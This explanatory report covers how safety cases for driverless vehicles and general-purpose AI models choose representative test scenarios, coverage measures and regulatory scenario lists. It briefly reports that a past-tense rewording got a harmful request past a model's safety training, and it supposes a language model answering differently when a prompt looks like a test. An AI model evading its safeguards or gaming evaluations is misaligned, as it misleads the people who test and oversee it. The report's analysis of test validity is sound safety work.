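# How safety cases choose which scenarios count as representative

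## Background on safety cases, scenarios and operational design domains

A company that wants to run driverless taxis has to defend a claim such as "this vehicle is safe in this city". It usually does so with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The vehicle will encounter more situations than anyone can write down, such as a cyclist swerving round a parved van in the rain or a broken traffic light beside a school, and each can occur at different speeds, distances and times of day. The company can examine thousands or even millions of situations in simulation, on test tracks and on the road, but it can't examine them all. Its claim about the whole city therefore depends on a finite list of situations, and on some reason to think the list is representative, in one of the word's several senses, of the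 rest.

The same difficulty arises for other machine-learning systems, including frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Automated driving has a more developed vocabulary for it, and most of the terms below come from that field or the nuclear industry.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases began in heavy industry. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces them to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Those disasters led to recommendations that operators argue explicitly for the safety of their systems.

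The parts of a safety case have changed little since *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) described them. A claim states a property of the system. Evidence supports the claim, and may consist of established facts, assumptions, or smaller claims with their own arguments. The argument links the evidence to the claim by a rule of inference, which can be deterministic (a proof that software meets its specification), probabilistic (a failure rate estimated from reliability tests) or qualitative (compliance with a code of practice). Because one claim can serve as evidence for another, a full safety case is structured as a tree, which can be a lot of work to build. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the software of one Canadian reactor's protection system took around 50 person-years, which was probably more than it took to write the software.

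Suppose the company claims that the taxi avoids hitting cars that cut in ahead of it. It might support this by claiming that the taxi recognises a car changing lane, that it then brakes early enough, and that the cut-ins used in testing adequately cover the ones it will meet. Recordings with known answers can serve as evidence about recognition, and track measurements as evidence about braking. But the third claim compares the tester's list with the city's traffic, so measurements of the taxi alone can't establish it. If that claim is false, the results on recognition and braking still hold for the cases tested, but it no longer follows from them that the taxi will avoid hitting cars that cut in on the city's roads.

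In a safety case, "safe" means safe for a given application in a given environment. Bishop and Bloomfield define it this way, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* definition has nearly the same wording. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, not the absence of accidents. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues adopt this definition in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) and regard some incidents on public roads as inevitable.

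### Scenarios, from a sentence to exact numbers

A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings at one moment, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) still uses that distinction. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer noticed that the car industry's development process requires conflicting levels of detail in scenarios. Experts looking for hazards want plain language, engineers writing technical requirements want ranges of physical quantities, and a test needs one exact value for each quantity. They proposed a level of description for each of these three uses.

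A functional scenario is a description in words: "On a motorway, a car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the automated vehicle." A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range. With invented figures, the cut-in might look like this:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | A mild concrete scenario | A severe concrete scenario |
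|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated vehicle | 80–130 km/h | 110 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60–120 km/h | 80 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Gap as the other car crosses the lane line | 10–60 m | 20 m | 10 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–6 s | 4 s | 2 s |

In the mild case, the automated vehicle gains on the other car at 30 km/h and would reach it in 2.4 seconds if neither driver reacted. In the severe case, it gains at 70 km/h and would reach the car in half a second. Avoiding contact by braking alone would then take a deceleration of about 19 metres per second squared, roughly twice what tyres can achieve on a dry road. The same ranges also include cut-ins by a car that is pulling away, which pose hardly any danger. All of these cut-ins belong to one scenario class, a group of scenarios that testers treat as one kind, so that testing some of them counts as testing them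 all. A report that the vehicle "passed the cut-in class" therefore means little unless it specifies which cut-ins were tested.

Continuous ranges contain an unlimited number of concrete scenarios, as Menzel and colleagues point out. Rounding makes the number finite without making it small. In steps of 5 km/h, 5 metres and one second, the table's ranges give 7,865 concrete scenarios; halving every step gives 99,225. And four parameters are very few, since a truck could bring its dimensions, weight and engine power as well. Testers therefore sample. They divide ranges into groups that they expect to behave alike, try values at the boundaries, and combine values systematically. Menzel and colleagues accept that this produces test cases in an orderly way, but they find in it no method for determining a meaningful test coverage. (Coverage is the share of some stated list or space that a set of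 scenarios includes, so the figure means nothing until someone names the list.)

A logical scenario can also include probability distributions and correlations, such as gaps shrinking as traffic gets denser. These indicate which cut-ins are common, which ranges alone cannot do. Later work added the abstract scenario, a level between the functional and the logical, which expresses the functional scenario's description in a machine-readable formal language.

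Relevant details can be lost when a scenario described in words is turned into parameters. Somebody has to decide which quantities the phrase "moves into the gap" stands for. If nobody includes the other car's indicator, or the ladder sliding off its roof, no test will vary them, but coverage of the table can still reach 100%. Completeness is the separate problem of whether the list or space used to measure coverage omits anything that matters. On the related question of requirements, Menzel and colleagues think a complete set is impossible for the higher levels of driving automation.

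### Operational design domains

The "city" in the taxi company's claim also needs a description. That description is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the makers of an automated driving system (ADS) designed it to work. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) supplies a vocabulary for ODDs. It covers fixed surroundings, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as snowfall, lighting and radio connectivity; and moving elements, which are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that develops standards for the car industry, gives the examples of a slow shuttle, whose ODD might be predefined urban routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system, whose ODD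 might be four-lane divided roads in dry weather.

Narrowing an ODD quickly shortens the list of scenarios, because each condition multiplies the number of combinations. Four kinds of weather, three of lighting, six road types and 20 manoeuvres by other traffic make 1,440 combinations. If the makers restrict the system to motorways in dry weather and daylight, only 20 combinations remain, one for each manoeuvre.

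ISO uses the term target operational domain for the real conditions an ADS may meet where its operator deploys it. The term describes a place, whereas the ODD is a specification of a system. ISO states that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain. It calls for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle is outside its ODD, and for tests with scenarios from outside the ODD. A developer who excludes rain from the ODD, for example, still has to show that the vehicle will detect rain and respond safely, because rain can start halfway through a trip that began on a dry road.

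*ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish project on arguing the safety of automated vehicles, distinguishes four ways of keeping a vehicle inside its ODD. Designers can build a limit into the vehicle, such as a top speed of 60 km/h. The vehicle can check a condition before it accepts control. The developer can define some conditions statically, in advance. The vehicle has to measure the remaining conditions with its sensors as it drives. In the project's truck example, the ADS asks the driver to take over when it detects that its ODD is about to end. If the driver does not respond, the truck slows to a stop in its lane.

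Vehicles rely mostly on their sensors to detect changes in the weather, and Loba and colleagues give an example of a safety argument that covers this. Their example is an automated truck running between logistics centres, with an ODD that includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The top claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves this ODD. The supporting claims are that it determines road type and snowfall correctly, that it recognises from these that it has left the ODD, and that this recognition triggers a "minimal risk manoeuvre", the fallback that brings the truck to a safer state. Like a list of test scenarios, a safety argument can be incomplete. The general template behind the example lacked the claim that recognition leads to action. Loba and colleagues added it, and they take such an omission as a sign that the template itself needs repair.

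They also suggest monitoring how often the truck, once in service, fails to detect snowfall. A truck that misses heavy snow keeps driving in weather it wasn't designed for, because nothing prompts it to stop. Recognising heavy snow is probably easier than driving in it, but a developer still needs a separate list of test cases for recognition, including light snow, spray and a dirty lens.

ODD boundaries are also getting harder to draw. Experts have traditionally written ODDs by hand, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving them from data because the manual approach fails for complex systems. A boundary derived this way depends on what the data contain.

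### Risk as a set of scenarios

The practice of describing danger as a list of scenarios is older than automated driving. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, drew on their work in nuclear safety to define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* it would do. The risk is the whole set:

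R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They disliked the shorthand "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare catastrophe the same score as a frequent nuisance. They preferred to plot, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. For a vehicle, the probability *p* depends partly on how often the system meets a given scenario class in use (its exposure) and partly on how well it handles those scenarios.

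Kaplan and Garrick recognized that their scenarios were categories. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, much as one logical scenario covers many cut-ins. They also knew that critics had objected to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US analysis of nuclear accidents, on the grounds that the real list of scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis could miss scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the conclusion that reactors should therefore not be built, since a risk analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. But they accepted the criticism of the method and added a category N + 1, "other", which contains every scenario not on the list.

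That makes the list logically complete, but the analyst still has to estimate how often to expect something from the "other" category. Kaplan and Garrick did this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The evidence is that nothing in the category has happened yet, because analysts would have listed any such event separately. If surprises arrive independently at a steady rate λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Over 100 years of combined operating experience, that chance is about 0.00005 for a rate of one surprise in ten years, and about 0.90 for a rate of one in a thousand years. A record with no surprises therefore almost rules out frequent ones, but it barely changes what the analyst already believed about rare ones.

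Moving each surprise onto the list when it occurs also weakens that evidence, because it resets the record of the "other" category to zero. An analyst who has added ten entries in ten years can report the same clean record as one who has added none, although the first has much better reason to expect another surprise. The rate at which the list grows would be more informative. Bayes' theorem also supplies only a frequency here, while the triplet requires a damage figure as well, which is hard to estimate for an event nobody has imagined.

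Warg's project argued that listing every situation an ADS could meet is intractable and unnecessary for setting safety goals, and tried to avoid the problem by classifying outcomes. A collision with a pedestrian is the same type of incident however it happens, and a short list of incident types can be complete by definition. Each type then gets a maximum acceptable frequency. These limits define what the safety case has to show, but testing whether the vehicle stays within them involves particular situations, so someone must still choose the scenarios.

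### General-purpose AI models

Defining an ODD requires describing the setting in which a system will operate, but a general-purpose AI model has no natural counterpart to a road type or a speed limit. Its input can be almost any text, and the same model may serve a pupil, a hospital and a fraudster within the same minute. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that without a defined operating envelope, the number of applications makes the risks of such models intractable to evaluate, and proposed defining an ODD around a selected application. This helps a hospital that uses a model only to summarise records more than it helps a developer who releases one model for all uses. Small changes of input can also matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got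 it past a model's safety training, and there is no obvious way to detect such changes as a car's sensor might detect snowfall. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers of military AI agents declare a bounded mission and sample from it, which would at least give them a defined whole against which to measure coverage, though it concedes that the method does not yet transfer cleanly from driving. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, concluding that for many safety-critical uses it may make more sense to build something simpler than to use a general-purpose model.

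## What it means for a set of scenarios to be representative

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published three papers, all called "Representative sampling", about what writers mean when they call a sample representative. *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis* (Ochsner, 2021) reports that they found five meanings in newspapers and other non-scientific writing, a sixth in science and three more in statistics, so the number of meanings grew as the texts became more technical. A developer who calls a set of driving scenarios representative could mean any of several things, and these support different conclusions about safety.

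One meaning of "representative" is just an unsupported assertion, which Kruskal and Mosteller paraphrased as "Take my word, without evidence, that my sample will not lead you astray." In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) reviewed 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a 2021 machine-learning conference and found that ten still made this kind of assertion.

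### Typical cases, miniatures, spreads and worst cases

*The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) reports that investigators in the later 19th century often studied only typical people and avoided extreme ones. In driving, a typical scenario would be one car following another at a steady distance on a dry afternoon. Typical scenarios are useful for explaining what a system does, or for checking quickly that an update hasn't broken it. But a safety argument has to deal with extreme scenarios, which this approach leaves out.

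In 1895, Anders Kiaer, the director of Norway's statistical office, began to promote a survey method that aimed to represent the whole country in miniature. He chose towns, streets and rural districts in proportion to census figures, and told his staff to visit well-to-do and poor-looking houses as well as middle-class ones. By the same approach, a representative set of scenarios for an automated taxi would contain rain, darkness and cut-ins as often as the taxi meets them. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that earlier work on automated driving defined representativeness in a similar way, as the similarity between the distribution of conditions in the scenario set and the distribution in the target operational domain.

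A sample meant as a miniature of a population can match it only on the attributes that somebody chose to compare. Chasalow and Levy (2021) explain in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that matching on every variable is impossible, partly because the sample would also have to match on every combination of variables. Ochsner repeats a calculation in which eight ordinary survey variables, such as sex, family size and income level, produce 57,600 combinations, and one person per combination would hardly be enough.

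A set is representative in the coverage sense if it contains at least one member of every relevant group, however rare the group is. The groups don't have to appear in proportion to their share of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard nickname this sense "Noah's Ark". Of the 108 dataset papers they read, 66 used it and 15 used the miniature sense. They warn that a sample built strictly for coverage will probably not match the population's distribution, so averages taken from it will be inaccurate.

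A sample can also be good enough for a stated purpose without resembling the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, drawing on the third of the 1979 papers, give the example of a small subset showing that something supposedly universal is missing in some places. If a taxi drives past a stopped school bus even once, that refutes the claim that it always stops for school buses, however the tester found the case. The same observation would be nearly useless for estimating how often the taxi makes this mistake. Whether a set of scenarios is good enough therefore depends on the claim it supports in the safety case.

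Engineers also use a sense of "representative" that doesn't come from surveys, in which one worst case bounds all the others. If a lift's cable holds at the maximum load, it will hold at every lower load, because the force on it only rises with the weight in the lift. Some driving questions have the same structure: a vehicle that can brake in time for a 10-metre gap can also do it for a 20-metre gap at the same speeds. But no vehicle could avoid the most extreme cut-ins by braking, so somebody has to work out the hardest one a vehicle could avoid. The set also needs a worst case for each way of failing, since what is worst for the brakes may be easy for the camera, as a nearby car fills more of the image than a distant one. With a learned component, performance is not guaranteed to decline steadily as conditions get harder, so a vehicle might cope with heavy rain and fail in drizzle.

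### Why a miniature and a set of dangerous cases can't replace each other

Suppose that one traffic encounter in 10,000 is dangerous. If a tester draws 1,000 encounters at random from the city's traffic, the sample fairly reflects that traffic, but there is about a 90% chance that it contains no dangerous encounters. The taxi could then pass every test without the tester learning how it handles danger.

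A colleague runs 1,000 dangerous encounters instead and sees 20 collisions, or 2%. If the taxi collides only in dangerous encounters, that rate implies two collisions per million encounters in the city just described and 200 per million in a city where one encounter in 100 is dangerous. The test results are the same for both cities, so they aren't enough on their own to estimate the overall frequency of harm.

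Sampling theory offers a way to combine the two. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman attached the word "representative" to the method of sampling and took it off the sample. As Chasalow and Levy explain, cases may then have unequal chances of selection, as long as the analyst knows those chances and can use them as weights. Bethlehem credits Horvitz and Thompson with the general result in 1952: selection probabilities that are known and greater than zero are enough for a useful estimate. A tester can therefore run mostly dangerous scenarios and correct for it afterwards. If scenario class *k* occurs *w*ₖ times per thousand kilometres, and the system causes harm in a fraction *f*ₖ of those occurrences, the harm per thousand kilometres is

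H = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K

The tests estimate the fractions *f*, but the exposures *w* have to come from observing real traffic, for example by measuring how often a child runs out from behind a parked van. It is even harder to ensure that every probability of selection is greater than zero. A kind of scenario that nobody thought of could not have been selected, and weighting the results cannot make up for the missing tests.

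Not everyone accepts Neyman's position. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) argues that representativeness is a relation between one sample and one population on particular dimensions, and that random sampling doesn't guarantee it. For example, a properly conducted random draw may contain no dangerous scenarios, which makes it useless for a safety case. Kruskal and Mosteller would keep the word "representative" only for probability sampling, and only if the writer also describes the procedure. It seems reasonable to ask a safety case for both the procedure that chose the scenarios and a count of what it chose.

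### Coverage of what?

Some definitions of coverage can't produce a percentage, though a percentage looks more definite than the word "representative". *SCOUT* (2025), which presents a tool for assessing scenario coverage, defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Calculating a percentage from this definition would first require a complete list of those conditions, behaviours and hazards.

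An ODD might have ten attributes, such as weather, lighting and road type, with four possible values each. That makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A tester might decide to count only pairs of values, such as "snow at night". There are 45 ways to choose two attributes from ten and 16 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 720 pairs. Every test sets all ten attributes and so covers 45 pairs, which means 16 tests would be enough if no pair were repeated. That is not usually achievable, and *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) estimates that the real number can be two or three times the ideal one. That gives 32 to 48 tests here. The table shows the most that 48 tests could cover for each unit of counting.

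| What the tester counts | Number in the ODD | Most that 48 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 720 | 100% |
| Groups of three | 7,680 | 75% |
| Groups of four | 53,760 | 19% |
| Groups of six | 860,160 | 1.2% |
| Full combinations of ten | 1,048,576 | 0.005% |

A developer could honestly report 100% or 0.005% for the same 48 tests. Möhlmann, Gerwinn and Garcia Padilla (2019), in *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*, use another unit, the estimated probability that a random piece of recorded driving fits some scenario in the catalogue. If a fifth of all driving takes place in one common combination of conditions, a single catalogue entry for that combination could add 20 percentage points on that measure. They add that the estimate holds only relative to how the recordings were made, which is true of coverage metrics for driving data generally.

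None of these figures measures completeness. Suppose someone notices that all 48 tests used a clean camera lens, and adds the state of the lens to the ODD as an eleventh attribute with four values. The number of pairs rises to 880, of which the tests cover 760, so pair coverage falls from 100% to 86% even though the vehicle and the tests haven't changed. A developer who wants a high figure therefore has some reason not to look for an eleventh attribute.

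### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Covering pairs would be enough if failures never needed more than two conditions at once. Kuhn and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and NASA, examined how close ordinary software comes to this by counting the conditions that had to be true together to trigger each recorded failure. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives the example of a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. Neither condition alone triggered the failure.

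Studies of software failures have found that only a few conditions are usually needed to trigger one. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 came with enough detail to analyse, and tests of all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in those. The most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and found a similar pattern. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the "interaction rule", which holds that all or nearly all failures involve between one and six factors. NIST describes tests of every four-way to six-way combination as "effectively exhaustive", but concedes that they can't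 guarantee to find every defect.

If the rule held for the ten-attribute ODD, it would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Covering every group of six values takes at least 4,096 tests, and perhaps 8,000 to 12,000 in practice. That is about 1% of the full combinations and manageable in simulation.

Even conventional software gives reasons for caution. Two thirds of the medical recalls lacked the detail needed to count the conditions behind the failure. Failures that need many conditions are probably the hardest to reproduce and describe, so they may be over-represented among those recalls. Results also varied within a single program. When other researchers tested the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, all-pairs tests found over 80% of the bugs in two categories of planning flaw but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Kuhn and colleagues also mention the Mars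 Pathfinder mission, where a complicated series of events deadlocked critical processes. They restrict their argument to variables with a few discrete values and to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, but driving consists largely of continuous quantities and sequences of events.

A more basic doubt is whether these findings apply to learned systems, since none of the programs in these studies was a neural network. In ordinary code, a programmer writes a branch such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2", and such branches rarely combine many conditions. A trained network computes its output from all the pixels of an image together, without a branch for each of the tester's attributes. Those attributes aren't its inputs, either. The medical device's program read the altitude setting directly as a number, whereas "wet road, dusk, cyclist" is a person's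 summary of an image. Two images can fit that summary equally well and differ in a detail that changes the network's output.

The interaction rule may well hold for the conventional code around a network, such as the logic that decides when to hand control back to a driver, but the NIST data don't support assuming that it holds for the network itself. Covering pairs or triples of conditions still avoids obvious gaps in a test plan with little effort, but a developer shouldn't call the result exhaustive.

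### From tested scenarios to safety in use

A developer whose vehicle passes every scenario in its set needs six premises to conclude that the vehicle is safe in its city. If one of them is false, the vehicle may still be safe, but the tests no longer show that it is. Someone who is 95% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 74% sure that all six are true.

1. The description of the domain is correct. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, polled voters about the presidential election using a list of 10 million people. The names came mostly from telephone directories and car registration records, as the textbook section *Representation*, in *Bit by Bit*, explains. No sample from that list, however large, could include a voter who wasn't on it. Survey researchers call such a gap "coverage error", although it is a failure of completeness in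 the vocabulary of scenario testing. An ODD for a city has the same fault if its authors forget that crowds walk in the road outside the stadium on match days.

2. The set spans the domain. The 48 tests above cover every pair of values and miss at least a quarter of the groups of three. One of the missing groups might be low sun, a wet road and a cyclist, where the glare off the road hides the cyclist.

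3. The system behaves alike within each class. Testers can't avoid relying on this, because the number of classes has to stay finite and manageable, as *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) points out. A failure aboard the warship USS Yorktown, which Kuhn and colleagues describe, shows how one member of a class can differ from the rest. A tester might easily have treated all the numbers that fit a certain database field as equivalent. Somebody entered a zero, the software tried to divide by it, and the resulting network crash disabled the ship.

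4. The weights match exposure. Collecting more data doesn't ensure this. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, describe a Dutch household survey in which a second month of interviews raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%. The share of respondents with a parent born abroad went from 12.9% to 12.5%, further from the 15.0% in the full sample. In the same way, a taxi company that records another million kilometres with its daytime drivers will learn little about how often it would meet drunk pedestrians at night.

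5. The tests reproduce the real situation. Suppose the pedestrian in a track test is a dummy on a metal platform, and the platform returns a stronger radar echo than a child would. The vehicle may be braking for the platform. A language model could create a similar problem if it answered differently whenever a prompt looked like a test.

6. The domain and the system stay as they were. The rocket Ariane 5 flew with software that engineers had carried over from Ariane 4. Its horizontal velocity was higher than the older rocket's, a numerical conversion failed, and the first flight ended in disaster. A change to the system can do similar damage in a domain that hasn't changed at all. If a developer retrains a driving network to handle snow, the training also alters the weights that the network uses in sunshine, so last year's results for sunny roads may no longer apply.

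## Scenario lists drawn up by experts and required by regulators

Engineers at a self-driving taxi company can list much of what their taxis will meet in a new city before any of them has driven there. They know that cars cut in, that children run out from behind parked vans and that low sun blinds cameras. Expert methods for choosing scenarios are meant to make this knowledge systematic, so that the list depends less on which experts wrote it. Regulators have written parts of such lists into law, and they also have to decide who judges whether a list is long enough.

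### How experts derive scenarios

The German research project PEGASUS (2016 to 2019) developed test methods for automated driving on motorways. Its engineers described the road scene in six layers. The table shows these layers for the cut-in.

| Layer | What it describes | Example for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road layout and surface | Three lanes, a slight bend, worn asphalt |
| 2 | Roadside structures and signs | A crash barrier and a speed limit sign |
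| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks that narrow the lanes |
| 4 | Vehicles, people and other movable objects | The car cutting in, and a truck ahead of it |
| 5 | Weather and light | Rain at dusk |
| 6 | Digital information | A radio warning about a queue ahead |

An analyst goes through the layers in order and asks what in each could make the manoeuvre harder. This makes it difficult to forget roadworks altogether, and it lets different teams describe the same scene in the same terms. But the layers describe the vehicle's surroundings, so a dirty camera lens has no obvious place in any of the six, and an analyst could fill them all in carefully without ever testing the vehicle with a dirty lens.

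Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, listed national scenario projects, including Germany's and the Japanese project SAKURA. He described the ideal as a common international database against which manufacturers would have to demonstrate their vehicles' performance. Because the timetable was short and scenarios differ between countries, he suggested that manufacturers might first build their own databases, to be merged later, and show that their tools gave sufficient coverage.

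A follow-on German project called VVM (2019–2023) moved from motorways to urban intersections, which have far more kinds of road user and far more ways for their paths to cross. Its researchers developed a method called criticality analysis, in which analysts look for the features that make situations dangerous, such as a parked van that blocks the view, instead of listing whole situations. They propose a causal explanation (the driver sees a child later and has less time to brake) and check it against data or simulation. One feature can appear in thousands of situations, so the list of features should be much shorter than the list of situations.

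If analysts keep looking and find fewer and fewer new features, that is some evidence that the list is nearly complete. The evidence is weaker if the same people did all the looking, because they may have run out of ideas.

*Road vehicles* (ISO 34502, 2022) includes an annex on criticality analysis. The standard proposes two starting points for finding hazardous scenarios, the scenario space and the system. It applies to motorways and similar limited-access roads, so a city taxi company can use this method but can't claim that the standard was written for its case.

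An analyst who starts from the scenario space examines the traffic, the road and the weather, and considers only general physical limits of the vehicle, such as a sensor's field of view. This approach appeals to regulators because the results can be reused for any system that will drive in the same conditions. But an analysis this general leaves out the weaknesses of particular designs. ISO's example is a machine-learning algorithm's limited ability to classify an object correctly.

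An analyst who starts from the system asks how this particular vehicle could go wrong, then looks for situations that would make it do so. If the developers know their training images contain few people carrying large objects, for example, they have a good reason to test a pedestrian carrying a mattress. Someone working only from the scenario space would probably write "pedestrian crosses the road" and treat all pedestrians alike. Starting from the system therefore matters a great deal for learned components, and it requires knowledge that only the developer is likely to have.

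Even the developer may not know enough about a system's inner workings to analyse how it could fail. Some newer vehicles use an "end-to-end" system, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do, so there is no separate perception module whose failures an analyst could work through. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules, reports that Japan raised concerns about such systems in October 2026 because their decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

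### Known and unknown hazards

A vehicle can cause harm without any part of it breaking. Its camera may work as designed and still be unable to see through fog. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of danger, which it calls a lack of "safety of the intended functionality". The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
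|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Low sun hides a cyclist from the camera, and the developer has seen it happen | The taxi follows another car on a dry afternoon |
| **Unknown** | The taxi doesn't recognise a person carrying a mattress, and nobody has tried it | A carnival float blocks the lane, and the taxi would stop for it, but nobody has tried that either |

ISO 34502 defines a scenario as hazardous if harm occurs unless someone or something other than the ADS prevents it. Whether a scenario is hazardous therefore depends on the system as well as the situation. The scenario with the cyclist in low sun may be hazardous for a taxi that relies on cameras but not for one that also has radar.

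The developer has to reduce both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazards, it can improve the system or restrict the ODD, then test whether the change worked. It has to find unknown hazards before it can do the same for them. Finding a hazard moves it from the bottom row of the table to the top, but the risk stays the same until the developer addresses it.

Nobody can count the hazards that remain unknown, so it is hard to tell how well the search for them is going. If a developer's list of known hazards grows from 40 to 60, there may be 20 fewer left to find, or there may be many more than the developer thought. Kaplan and Garrick had the same problem with their "other" category. ISO suggests looking for unknown hazards by varying the properties of known hazardous scenarios. This is sensible, since a system that misses one cyclist in low sun may well miss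 others, but it will mostly find hazards similar to the known ones. ISO 34502 also has an annex on constrained random testing, which could find less similar hazards, though the constraints still have to come from somebody's description of what is possible.

ISO 34505, published in 2025, covers how to evaluate test scenarios and turn them into test cases. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case and doesn't prescribe a set of driving tests. It has long lists of topics that the safety case should consider, which helps developers avoid overlooking something, but they still have to decide what each topic means for their own vehicle.

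### The European Union's minimum list

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. Part 1 of its Annex III contains a minimum set of traffic scenarios, which manufacturers must use wherever they are relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain. The set covers lane changes, turning and crossing, emergency manoeuvres, motorway entries and exits, toll stations and automated valet parking. A manufacturer may depart from the listed parameters, but it must then document its own assumptions, support them with data from vehicles in service, and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

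The regulation is unusually exact about cut-ins. It requires the vehicle to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above a threshold. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, taken here at the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The thresholds in the regulation's table follow from

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where *v* is the closing speed, β the maximum deceleration, ρ the time the vehicle needs to start braking, and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted, the regulation sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds.

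At a closing speed of 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, the automated vehicle closes 1.1 metres before its brakes start to act. The build-up to full braking force adds the equivalent of 0.15 seconds at that speed, or 1.7 metres. The vehicle then needs 11.1²/(2 × 6) = 10.3 metres to bring the closing speed down to zero. The total is 13.1 metres, or 1.18 seconds at the initial closing speed. If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.8 seconds, which is more than 1.18, so the automated vehicle must avoid hitting it.

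For a bus with standing passengers, the regulation assumes a maximum deceleration of only 2.4 metres per second squared in cut-ins, because hard braking would throw them off their feet. This raises the threshold at 40 km/h to 2.47 seconds, so the bus may have no duty to avoid a collision in a cut-in where another vehicle would.

The mild cut-in from the background section has a closing speed of 30 km/h and 2.4 seconds to collision. The formula gives a threshold of 0.94 seconds at that speed, so any vehicle with belted passengers has to avoid the collision. The severe cut-in has a closing speed of 70 km/h and only half a second to collision, which is below the threshold of about 1.87 seconds. Below the threshold, the vehicle may switch from trying to avoid the collision to reducing its severity, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

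The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. It applies "independently of environmental conditions", even though no tyre can decelerate a vehicle at 6 metres per second squared on ice. A manufacturer would presumably have to exclude ice from the ODD or avoid the collision without braking that hard.

In towns and on rural roads, the European Commission requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h, or an unobstructed cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. A child who runs out from behind a parked van is obstructed and probably moving faster than 5 km/h, so the vehicle must instead slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A taxi can meet this requirement and still hit the child, so passing the minimum set of scenarios doesn't show that it handles such situations well.

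*Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French transport ministry paper, found the EU's list insufficient in places for a different reason: its scenarios mostly involve two actors, the automated vehicle and one other. The paper proposes adding vehicles that hide the other road user or prevent the automated vehicle from completing its manoeuvre. Adding a third actor lengthens the list very quickly, and leaves open whether to add a fourth.

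### The duty to look beyond the list

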